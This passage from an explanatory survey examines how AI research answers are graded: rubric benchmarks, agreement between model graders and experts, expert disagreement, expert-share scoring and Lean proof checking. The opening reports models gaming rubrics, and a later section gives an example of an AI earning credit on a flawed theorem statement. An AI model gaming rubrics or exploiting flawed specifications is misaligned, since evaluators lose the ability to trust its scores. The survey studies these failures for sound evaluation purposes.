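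This is good evidence that a model can get better at satisfying rubrics while its answers get worse, but the size of the effect may differ for other models and rubrics. The trained model was small, and its rubrics came from an automated pipeline. The rubrics physicians wrote for HealthBench are more balanced, with about 76% of the weight on including things and 22.5% on correctness and avoidance. Language models judged the overall quality of the answers, and a doctor might sometimes prefer the longer answer.

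Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce rubric gaming. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria during training, and checks for gaming by having a stronger model from a different family grade the same responses. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups criteria and gives a response credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it, so a model can't make up for missing a critical point by meeting easy criteria.

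Dixit and Hosseini recommend the opposite of grouping, and whether grouping helps depends on what the group requires. In the cancer task, a group that required both NECTIN4 and HER3 would make the rubric even less fair to other defensible choices. A group that required one or two recommended targets, correct figures for each and a reason for the choice would accept any well-supported recommendation. It would give no credit to a response that just listed all five targets.

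## Whether automated graders agree with experts

Most rubric benchmarks use a language model as the grader, so their scores are only useful if the model's verdicts resemble an expert's. Because expert verdicts are expensive, researchers often measure whether several model graders agree with each other instead. Graders can agree closely with each other and still often disagree with experts.

### What the grader receives and returns

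In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) print the full instructions for their grader. It receives one response and one criterion, and it has to reply YES or NO. It doesn't see the question that the response answers. A program repeats this for every criterion.

The graders in *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) also check one criterion at a time, but they must give a short reason and can reply that they cannot assess it. Other developers show the grader the whole rubric and ask for one overall mark. This takes fewer calls to the model, but one impressive feature of a response may then lead the grader to judge the rest more favorably.

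In each case, the grader applies criteria that someone else wrote. In LifeSciBench's cancer task, an expert and a model could agree that a response recommending F3 doesn't earn the points for choosing NECTIN4, even if F3 was a defensible choice.

### How often the verdicts match

Tkachenko and colleagues compared four models' grades with expert labels on over 3,400 response-criterion pairs from ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks. They also regraded 367 of the criteria by hand to see how non-experts like themselves would do.

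Rao and Callison-Burch used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to grade reports that three AI agents had written on 65 questions about AI research.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare research plans that a model wrote before and after special training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 research goals. Three leading models then graded the plans under the same guidelines and decided by majority vote.

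| Verdicts compared | Source | Cases | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | Rao and Callison-Burch | 2,793 verdicts each | 0.53 |
| Each of four models and experts | Tkachenko and colleagues | Over 3,400 | 0.56 to 0.58 |
| GPT-5 mini and experts | Tkachenko and colleagues | 367 | 0.455 |
| Non-expert humans and experts | Tkachenko and colleagues | 367 | 0.281 |
| Majority of three models and expert consensus | Goel and colleagues | 100 research goals | 0.297 |

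GPT-5 mini matched the expert label on 72.5% of the 367 criteria, and the non-experts matched it on 64.0%. This is a good argument for using a model instead of an untrained person. But the model differed from the expert on about 100 criteria, and without a second expert's verdicts it is hard to tell how many of those were the model's mistakes.

The kappa for research plans may be low (0.297) partly because the experts themselves disagreed on this task. All three agreed on only 33 of the 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, so three experts voting independently at that rate would be unanimous on about 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 37% of goals. The experts generally preferred the trained model's plans but hardly agreed on which goals were exceptions, so there was little consensus for the model graders to match. Goel and colleagues conclude that automated grading is noisy for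 a single plan but still useful in aggregate.

In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, Claude and Gemini graded reports from three agents. The two graders ranked the agents in the same order overall, but their rankings matched on only 15 of the 65 questions, when random orders would match on about 11. Their scores also differed a lot. Claude gave OpenAI's agent 62.0%, while Gemini gave it 77.1% for the same reports.

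The two graders disagreed on 27.9% of criteria that asked for critical analysis, compared with 14–15% of those that asked for a list of items or for depth. The researchers sorted the criteria by keywords, so these categories are rough, but the difference makes sense because it is easier to check whether a report names three methods than whether it compares them critically. Questions with several defensible answers probably need more criteria that ask for critical analysis.

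Average agreement can hide poor agreement on particular criteria, even in a subject with clear answers. In a test on college chemistry, Gemini 3 Flash matched the human graders on 80.7% of 819 verdicts when given five graded examples. In a separate run, it matched them on only 5 of 32 verdicts for a criterion that gave partial credit for an incomplete explanation.

### Why agreement between graders can mislead

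Two graders may agree because they make the same mistake. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) gives an example from HealthBench, where one criterion is met only if the response does not ask the user for more information. Han and Kim wrote a test response containing only questions, and both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna marked the criterion as met. Haiku's explanation was correct that the response failed the criterion, but its verdict was the opposite.

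Their main experiment tested whether a rubric that makes graders agree more also brings them closer to human judgement:

1. Five models from three companies graded a small sample, which showed the clauses of each rubric that caused the most disagreement.
2. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote those clauses to make them clearer, without seeing any human grades.
3. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way.
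4. The five models graded new items with each version, and Han and Kim compared the results with existing human ratings.

On SummEval, a set of news summaries, agreement among the five models rose from 0.577 to 0.646, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two graders and for graded scales. The control had little effect, so the increase depended on choosing the disputed clauses. But agreement with the expert ratings, measured as a rank correlation, changed by only −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021).

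This is probably because the rewriting model had no information about what the experts meant. For example, if a clause requires a summary to include "the important points", rewriting this as "every person and organisation named in the article" would make it easier for graders to agree, but the experts may have meant the main events.

This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Agreement among the models clearly rose on only one of the three datasets. On HealthBench, the rewritten criteria covered just 15% of the test items, and on a set of chatbot dialogues the rise was too small to count under the rules Han and Kim set beforehand. The interval for SummEval is also consistent with a small improvement. Still, one clear case is enough to show that rising agreement among graders doesn't prove they are getting closer to experts.

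Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) make a stronger claim in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, that most of the agreement between graders comes from the structure of the rubric they share. They had three models grade writing tasks. When each model wrote its own rubric, the correlation between their scores averaged only 0.24. When all three used the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still wrote their own criteria under them, it rose to 0.62. They attribute 62% of the agreement to the shared structure because the rise of 0.38 is about that share of the new correlation.

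The experiment shows only that high agreement under one rubric is little evidence that another reasonable rubric would give the same scores. Graders with different rubrics partly judge different things. One may judge a ghost story by its atmosphere and another by its grammar, so they would disagree even if each applied its rubric perfectly. Shared headings remove some of that ambiguity, just as adding "in dollars" would have done for the AI agents that analysed trading volume. The experiment used the output of only two models and no human grades, so it can't show whether the headings made the graders more accurate.

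One of their examples is better evidence that graders share blind spots. A model wrote an investor pitch for a tutoring company in China, where the government had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. Claude Opus 4.5 gave it 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9, with praise for its professional style. The researchers then had the graders write down relevant background knowledge first. Claude's mark fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, while Gemini stayed at 9.9. The graders agreed less because two of them had identified serious problems.

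### Judging whether a research idea is new

Developers of AI systems that propose research ideas often use another model to judge how novel the ideas are. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six such judges for Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute.

Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* took two pools of ideas from ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. One had 154 ideas from highly rated papers whose novelty most reviewers praised and none disputed. The other had 145 from poorly rated papers with the opposite reviews. A third pool had 154 ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced from only the name of a research area, and the team assumed that these were less novel than the praised ones. To check this, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which idea came from the model,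 and chose the human idea every time. The best LLM judge had got most of these pairs wrong.

The judges then had to pick the more novel idea in each pair. One version of the instructions said that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Another version left this out and asked only which idea was novel. This change lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and changed its verdict on 86 of the 154 pairs that included an idea from Claude. Each verdict combined six attempts, and an even split counted as a tie, which was scored as wrong, so some of the 86 changes may have been from a choice to a tie.

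The instability is hard to predict. On pairs of human ideas, the same change moved GPT-5.4's accuracy by only about 7 points, but Claude Opus 4.6's by 21. A developer who tested both on human papers would have chosen GPT-5.4 as the steadier judge, but it did much worse on the AI-generated ideas that such judges are supposed to assess.

More expensive methods didn't reliably help. Showing the judges related papers improved some results by up to 16 points but left others unchanged or made them worse. In one case, a judge first agreed with the reviewers that a combination of two concepts was novel. After seeing a separate paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. Researchers can reasonably disagree about when such a combination is novel. Two systems built to assess novelty did worse than the cheapest set-up with an ordinary model.

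The study covers one field, and its judges are older than the leading models of late 2026. But it probably understates the problem for contested ideas, because the human pools excluded papers whose novelty reviewers disagreed about.

Graders may also avoid strong verdicts. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports that models tend to rate ideas as having medium novelty even when their own reasoning supports a higher or lower rating. Two graders with this habit would often agree, even if their ratings reflected little about the ideas.

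Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) report the sharpest conflict between automated graders and experts in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*. They compared research questions reconstructed from published papers with the best of five questions that GPT-5.5 wrote from the same background reading. In 50 cases, two experts and two models judged which question was less obvious.

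| Judge | Preferred the paper's question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 39 | 7 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 28 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 41 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 26 | 15 |

The experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases and the models agreed with each other in 52%, but an expert and a model agreed in only 22–40%. The experts thought that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and too close to the background papers, and the models' verdicts don't seem to reflect these problems.

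The experts didn't agree strongly on individual cases either. Given how often each preferred the paper's question, chance alone would produce about 49% agreement, so their kappa is only about 0.21. Kappa is below 0.1 for every pairing of an expert with a model. Two experts are also a small sample, and they may have recognised some published work even though they weren't told which question came from a paper. Even so, the models' preferences differed enough from the experts' that using the models instead would have reversed the study's conclusion.

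### The case for model graders

The strongest argument for model graders is their price. Han and Kim paid $236.69 for 129,770 grading requests, or about 0.2 cents each. GPQA paid its experts roughly $100 an hour, enough to buy about 55,000 of these model verdicts. Grading a long research report costs more than grading a news summary, but it also takes experts longer. In the study of research plans, 300 expert comparisons took 225 hours.

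Model graders can also be very consistent. When Tkachenko and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini eight times on the same criteria, its verdicts agreed with each other 97.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.943. GPT-6 Luna was less consistent, changing its score in about a quarter of Han and Kim's repeat comparisons on news summaries. Consistency has limited value when the verdicts are wrong. GPT-5 mini's kappa with experts was at most 0.58, so most of its disagreement with them wasn't random, and more runs would not remove it.

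Combining the marks of different models does not always improve on the best single grader. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model with the same rubrics but different graders, and the copies' HealthBench scores ranged from 29.6% to 33.9%. Training on the average of two graders' marks produced a score between those produced with each grader alone. The score exceeded the one produced with the best single grader only when training also ignored the 5% or so of responses on which the two disagreed most. Ignoring these responses probably removes many grading mistakes. But if two graders give higher marks to different defensible answers, it also removes the responses that show the difference, much as expert filters remove contested questions from benchmarks.

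These weaknesses matter less when the systems being compared differ clearly in quality. Song and colleagues found that pairs of graders ranked 32 models almost identically, with rank correlations of about 0.99, although their scores for individual responses correlated at only 0.72. As with a faulty answer key, averaging cancels out random errors but not a preference that the graders share.

### When a model matches experts as well as they match each other

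People sometimes argue that a model is good enough to replace a human grader if it agrees with humans as often as they agree with each other. Rao and Callison-Burch report results close to this standard on 100 artificial chatbot conversations. Gemini 3 Flash's kappa with the reference labels was 0.64 for factual accuracy and 0.72 for naturalness, while a second annotator averaged 0.69 across the criteria on half of the conversations. However, these were everyday conversations with synthetic labels, and the model did poorly at recognising overly long responses.

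If a model agrees with experts on settled questions as often as they agree with each other, that is a good reason to use it as a grader. For example, if two chemists agree on 95% of verdicts and the model agrees with each of them on 95%, replacing one chemist with the model should do little harm, provided its mistakes aren't concentrated in one kind of answer.

Comparing a grader's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other is much less informative on contested questions. Suppose 60% of experts would fail a response because they favour a different answer, and 40% would pass it. Two randomly chosen experts agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. A model that always gives the majority verdict agrees with a random expert 60% of the time, so it appears to do better than the experts even though it fails every response that defends the minority answer. If the experts are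 split evenly, a grader that chooses verdicts at random agrees with them 50% of the time, which is as often as they agree with each other.

A more useful test would check that the grader passes two equally well-argued responses that defend different acceptable answers. It should also include a badly argued response for each answer, because otherwise a grader that passes everything would get full marks.

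## Grading by expert review

Some test builders have experts grade responses directly, and studies of automated graders usually treat an expert's verdict as the standard to match. Expert review suits contested questions because an expert can accept a good answer that nobody anticipated. But it is slow and expensive, and experts often disagree.

### Six systems and an unsolved problem in physics

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance. Most superconductors work only when extremely cold, but cuprates, a class of ceramics that contain copper and oxygen, can work at up to about −140 °C. Physicists discovered superconductivity in cuprates in 1986 and still don't agree on its cause.

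Physicists have rival theories of how cuprates work partly because the evidence is scattered. There are several families of cuprates, and their properties change with temperature, magnetic field and doping (chemical changes that add or remove charge carriers). Physicists have studied them with more than a dozen techniques, each of which shows something different. A strange result might be a clue to how all cuprates work or a quirk of one material. Each theory explains at best some of the measurements, so which theory a physicist prefers depends partly on which measurements they think matter most, as it did for the chemists who disagreed about burning.

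In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI systems could guide a researcher through this field. Twelve experts wrote 67 questions, some with widely accepted answers and others on which measurements or theories conflict. Six systems answered them in December 2024. ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5 could search the web. Google's NotebookLM and a custom-built system instead drew on 1,726 experimental papers, most of which the researchers had found through 15 review articles the experts recommended.

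Nine experts graded the text of the answers without knowing which system had written them. Each expert took some of the questions and gave 0 (bad), 1 (ok) or 2 (good) on four criteria:

- **Balance:** the answer presents several perspectives when physicists disagree.
- **Completeness:** it doesn't leave out known experimental facts.
- **Brevity:** it is clear and doesn't ramble.
- **Evidence:** it rests on trustworthy experiments and cites them.

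The balance criterion makes this design suitable for contested questions. An answer has to describe the dispute and the main positions, but it doesn't have to favour the same theory as the grader.

NotebookLM got the highest grades for completeness, balance and evidence. The table gives p-values for the differences between its grades and each other system's. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two systems were equally good.

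| Compared with NotebookLM | Balance | Completeness | Brevity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Perplexity | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| Claude | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.011 | <0.001 |
| Gemini | <0.001 | 0.033 | 0.241 | 0.012 |
| Custom system | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.249 | <0.001 |

The paper says that NotebookLM was marginally more succinct than the web-based systems, but Venugopalan and Kim (2026), who both worked on the study, call it the least succinct of the six in *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*. Their account better fits the experts' comment that NotebookLM sometimes overdid its presentation of competing views.

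Guo and colleagues conclude that systems answer better when they work from vetted literature. But the custom system had the same papers as NotebookLM and didn't differ significantly from any of the web-based systems on completeness. On evidence, it trailed NotebookLM much more clearly than ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini did, so it probably did worse than those three. NotebookLM also had instructions to summarise the major points of view and to prefer experimental sources, which closely match two of the grading criteria. Its lead may come from those instructions as much as from the papers.

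### Where the experts found the answers weak

One question asked for the evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point, a doping level at which the material would change from one state to another at absolute zero. Some physicists think this point explains much of what cuprates do at higher temperatures. The experts expected ten lines of evidence, including a peak in the heat capacity at low temperatures, electrical resistance that rises linearly with temperature, and a jump in the density of charge carriers. Even the best answers covered only a few of the ten.

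This may be partly due to the wording of the question, which also told the systems to answer concisely. An answer that explained all ten points might have received a lower grade on brevity. But the experts also noticed that NotebookLM and the custom system had missed important papers in their own database because those papers didn't mention quantum critical points, even though a specialist would know that the measurements in them were relevant.

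All six systems did well on questions whose answer was a definite number, such as the doping level at which one cuprate goes through a particular change in its electronic structure. They had more trouble when published claims conflicted. For example, on a question about pairing symmetry, which describes how the pairing of electrons varies with direction, NotebookLM gave the dominant view correctly. It then cited early evidence for a different view in some cuprates, without explaining that later papers in its database had revised it. An expert could see that one side of the debate was out of date, but a student might have thought the answer was balanced.

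These observations come from the experts' comments. Guo and colleagues don't compare the grades on settled and contested questions, so the size of the difference is unknown.

The systems are now two years old, so we can learn little from the results about the leading models of late 2026. Guo and colleagues name this as a limitation, along with the difficulty of getting time from the few people who can grade such answers. The experts did the grading in early 2025, and by the time the paper appeared that November, some of them had noticed that newer models wrote better answers. Repeating the study would require the same busy people to grade hundreds of answers again.

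### What experts notice in open answers

Atomic layer deposition grows very thin films, for uses such as microchips, by exposing a surface to different gases in turn. In *Benchmarking large language models for materials synthesis*, Yanguas-Gil, Dearing and colleagues (2024) wrote 70 open questions about it and put them to GPT-4o. Seven of the eight co-authors, all experts in the field, then graded the answers independently on a scale from 1 to 5. They could choose which answers to review and produced 236 reviews.

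In AIP's *Evaluating generative AI for research using an open-ended benchmark* (2025), Yanguas-Gil argues that tests with fixed answers measure accuracy but not relevance or usefulness. GPT-4o's grades give this some support. It averaged 3.9 for accuracy, its highest score, compared with 3.7 for relevance, 3.6 for specificity and 3.7 for overall quality. Some of its answers were true but too vague to help, such as a range of growth rates where a researcher would expect a precise figure.

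One question asks for a good process for growing magnesium fluoride. GPT-4o suggested four possible sources of fluorine. The experts accepted two and rejected the other two because they could find no published process that used those gases for this material. If the answer key had listed only one fluorine source, a model could have been marked wrong for naming the other acceptable one, and someone writing a rubric might not have predicted the two rejected ones. Expert review depends on how well the experts know the literature, and Yanguas-Gil and colleagues cautiously describe the five or more cases they found as "suspected" hallucinations.

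The experts often disagreed about which answers were poor. They gave 34 grades of 1 or 2 for overall quality, spread over 25 questions, so at least 16 of those questions got only one low grade. Questions had 3.4 reviews on average, so another expert probably rated many of these answers average or better. The experts' average grades ranged from 3.2 to 4.1, although some of this variation could be because they reviewed different questions.

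They also disagreed widely about how difficult the questions were. Yanguas-Gil and colleagues attributed this to specialisation. Somebody who has spent years growing one material may find a question about it easy, while a colleague who works on another has to look up the answer. So even in a narrow field, an expert grader may not know the subject of a particular question well.

Yanguas-Gil's later review, *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026), acknowledges that relying on human experts limits how large such tests can be. It still makes expert grading of open questions the first of five steps for evaluating AI in materials research. Automated tests with up to thousands of questions come next, and the last step is a test in which an agent runs simulated equipment. This order makes sense if the experts' main job is to identify the kinds of mistakes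 a model makes, because automated tests can then measure how often it makes them.

### Comparing a model's work with a person's

Different experts may mean different things by a grade of 4. They can avoid this by comparing two pieces of work and saying which is better.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, used expert review to compare AI models with professionals. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations and are based on real work by people with an average of 14 years of experience. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked the human's work against a model's without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons.

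A grader can prefer a model's work to the human's if the model reaches a different conclusion and argues for it better. But graders also judge everything else they notice, including appearance. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain-text tasks and 46% on PDFs. Patwardhan and colleagues think Claude was particularly good at layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. They also warn that the text tasks came from different kinds of work, so format may not explain the whole gap.

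The graders could sometimes guess who had written an answer. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. This could bias the grades if graders have opinions about AI in general or about a particular company.

Expert grading is also expensive. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so testing one model would take about 2,000 hours if the experts did each comparison separately. At GPQA's pay rate of roughly $100 an hour, that would cost about $200,000.

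Later versions, such as Artificial Analysis's GDPval-AA, have used models as graders. According to a wiki page, systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, Gemini 3 Pro judged the work in the first edition, and the June 2026 edition sets human experts at about 1,000 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. Under the usual Elo formula, a model with 1,100 points should beat a human expert in 64% of comparisons. If the judge is still a model, though, that figure predicts the judge's preferences rather than those of experts.

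*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) also reused the tasks with a model as judge and checked it against human experts. The model and the experts agreed on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%), but with so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 56% to 87%. Up-to-date expert results are hard to find. For example, OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

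### Refereeing proofs

Mathematicians can accept any valid proof, even if it looks nothing like the one they had in mind. In February 2026, a group of them published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions that had come up in their own research. They hadn't made their answers to any of the ten public, and they kept the answers encrypted for a short time so that AI systems couldn't find them.

Google DeepMind reported that its Aletheia agent had solved six of the ten problems, based on the majority verdict of the experts who read its proofs. The experts were unanimous on all but one of the six. Proofs suit expert review about as well as anything does, because everything a referee needs is on the page. Even so, referees can disagree over whether a missing step is a detail any reader could fill in or a gap that invalidates the proof.

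### How often expert graders agree

Research reports leave much more room for disagreement than proofs. The largest set of figures here comes from Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They had AI agents write long reports answering research questions. For each of 5,651 pairs of reports on the same question, three experts from a pool of 16 independently chose the better one, considering things like usefulness, coherence and completeness.

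Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement by chance would be about 50%, so Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two graders, is

(0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.428

All three experts chose the same report in 57.8% of pairs, compared with 25% if they had all tossed coins.

| Topic | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 |
| Science and technology | 0.476 |
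| Daily life | 0.371 |
| Arts | 0.348 |

Lv and colleagues think the differences arise because claims about law and science are easier to verify. This is plausible, but even the figure for law is only moderate.

The experts would probably have agreed more if some of the reports had been bad. Lv and colleagues removed reports with obvious errors and kept only the best two for each question, so the experts had to choose between two decent reports. The experts all had at least a master's degree, but they weren't necessarily specialists in each report's topic, and specialists might have spotted more differences.

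The GDPval experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and Patwardhan and colleagues' automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. The grader looks close to the human level, but that level is a low standard for work that experts disagree about.

### Whether expert opinion is a sound standard

It makes sense to ask experts which answers to a question are acceptable. Their opinion is less reliable on what will turn out to be true or useful. Scientists disagree about such things in their own work, and their reviews of conference papers predicted citations poorly.

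In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote research ideas, and others reviewed those ideas and a language model's without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the researchers' but slightly less feasible.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, then examined the results of carrying out the ideas. They randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours running the experiments and wrote a four-page paper. Other experts reviewed the papers blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's earlier advantage disappeared, and the human ideas now scored higher on many measures.

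A researcher who carries out a good idea badly could lower its score, but random assignment makes this about equally likely for both kinds of idea. With only 43 projects, the final ranking is less certain than the drop in scores. The model is also old now. The second verdict is still an expert opinion, but a better-informed one, because the reviewers could see what the experiments had found.

This is good evidence that experts can be misled by how promising an idea sounds. The first reviewers may not have been careless, since some problems only show up when somebody tries the idea. The evidence is also a reason for caution about SnyderBench, whose graders saw study proposals but no results. Having more experts read the same proposals wouldn't help much if they all lack the same information.

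### What to do when experts disagree

Whether it helps to add more graders depends on why they disagree. Two very different situations would produce roughly the agreement that Lv and colleagues found:

- In every pair, 83% of experts prefer one report and 17% prefer the other.
- In 43% of pairs, all experts prefer the same report, and in the other 57% they are evenly split.

In the first situation, a majority of three experts picks the more popular report 92% of the time, and a majority of nine picks it 99% of the time. In the second, the majority verdict on an evenly split pair is as arbitrary as a coin toss, however many experts vote. Three verdicts per pair aren't enough to tell these situations apart, so having a much larger panel judge a sample of the pairs would help.

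The distinction also affects what a good automated grader could achieve. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for a model that predicts the majority verdict of the three experts. That limit is correct in the second situation, but in the first a model could reach 92%.

Discussion between experts helps most when one of them has overlooked something. The AmbigQA workers missed many valid answers on their own but mostly recognised them when they saw them. An expert who rejects a gas for growing a film might likewise change their mind if a colleague finds a paper that used it. Discussion is less useful when experts weigh the same evidence differently. Cuprate physicists have been debating their theories for four decades, so quick agreement on a grading panel might only mean that the junior members had deferred to the senior ones. Recording everyone's grade before the discussion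 would show who changed their mind.

Graders can deal more directly with contested questions by judging an answer's balance instead of its conclusion. Two physicists who favour different theories can both give full marks to an answer that explains each theory fairly. But they still have to agree on which disputes are unresolved. If graders reward every extra viewpoint, models will learn to present outdated claims as open questions, as NotebookLM did with pairing symmetry. Balance is also the wrong criterion for some tasks, because researchers often need to choose one hypothesis and argue for it.

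Test builders can publish the experts' disagreement with little extra work, whichever of these methods they use. Suppose four experts grade two answers on the 0 to 2 scale from the cuprate study. One answer gets 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the other gets 2, 2, 0 and 0. Both average 1, but the experts all find the first answer mediocre and are split on whether the second is good or bad. Guo and colleagues report only averages over all the experts, so this difference is lost. Yanguas-Gil and colleagues show each expert's average separately, so readers can at least see who graded strictly. If test builders published every individual grade, readers could also check whether a model's lead depends on one expert or one school of thought.

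## Checking results, accepting several answers and other ways to score

Test builders who collect several expert answers can store all of them instead of reducing them to one. They can also score responses without stored answers, by testing whether a solution works, waiting for events to settle the question, or measuring how well one answer predicts other answers.

### Keeping every expert's answer

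The simplest change is to list several accepted answers and give the mark for any of them. If 50% of experts answer X, 30% answer Y and 20% answer Z, the list includes all three.

The list of accepted answers depends on who is on the panel. If 20% of experts favour Z, a randomly chosen panel of five has about a one-in-three chance of including none of them (0.8⁵ = 0.33). A careless expert could also add an answer that nobody should accept. The grader also needs a rule for responses that name all three answers without choosing one.

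A list treats Z as equal to X, even though far fewer experts hold it. The alternative is to store the share of experts who hold each answer. This idea comes from work on labelling data, where people mark what a sentence means or what a picture shows. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued against the ideal of a single correct label and proposed "crowd truth", a record of how a crowd interprets the same sentence. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) adds that most projects miss the disagreement because they ask too few people or keep only the majority vote.

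Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gives the example of someone who is asked whether everything is OK and replies that they are just mad at their agent. Readers can reasonably take this as a yes or a no. Plank prefers the term "variation" to "disagreement", which implies that the views can't all hold, and distinguishes variation from errors such as lapses of attention. Plank urges researchers to publish every person's label and to compare models with the whole distribution of labels. Practice seems to be changing slowly. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025 and still criticise the field for treating disagreement as technical noise.

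To score a model against expert shares, a test builder can ask it for the probability that a randomly chosen expert would give each answer. A proper scoring rule then makes it best to state the probabilities the model really holds. One such rule, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for the expert's answer and 0 for the others. If p is the forecast for each answer and q is the share of experts who give it, the average penalty is

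1 − Σq² + Σ(p − q)²

With shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first two terms come to 0.62, and a model can't go below that.

| Forecast for X, Y and Z | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.70 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 1.38 |

Always answering X, the best strategy under right-or-wrong marking, scores worse here than admitting complete ignorance. Cross-entropy, one of the measures Plank lists, is even harsher, because it gives an infinite penalty to a model that assigns zero probability to an answer some experts give.

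The last row shows the method's main weakness, which is that it penalises a model for being right before most experts are. If Z is true and a model has found strong evidence for it that most experts haven't noticed, the model gets the worst score in the table. Expert shares still measure how accurately a model reports the state of opinion, which is useful for a literature review.

Aroyo and Welty would partly reject this objection, because they claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative and closest to consensus. This is fairly plausible for the meaning of a sentence, which depends on how people use words. It is much less plausible for chemistry, since phlogiston didn't exist even when most chemists believed in it. Test builders can keep all the labels without accepting that all truth outside mathematics is relative.

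Plank also says that distinguishing errors from real variation is an unsolved challenge. This is harder for research questions, because labeling a picture takes seconds, while an expert may need hours to reach an answer and someone else may need hours to find the mistake in it.

### Checking the product

For some tasks, a program can check whether a solution works without knowing any solution. Suppose the task is to find positive whole numbers x and y with x² − 2y² = 1. Scoring against an answer key with only (3, 2) would mark (17, 12) wrong. A one-line program that does the arithmetic would accept both, along with the infinitely many other solutions.

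Proof assistants do the same for proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and Mathlib is its main library. Mathematicians have formalised Hales's proof of Kepler's conjecture about packing spheres.

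The largest test of this method came in November 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis concerns a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after four checks:

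1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Three of these checks are largely mechanical, but the first depends on people. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example of a faulty statement. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. An AI system told to prove or disprove it could get credit just by setting all three variables to 0.

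A Lean expert would spot that mistake quickly, but some statements are much longer. One AI-written version of the theorem that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked its definitions of the most unusual groups.

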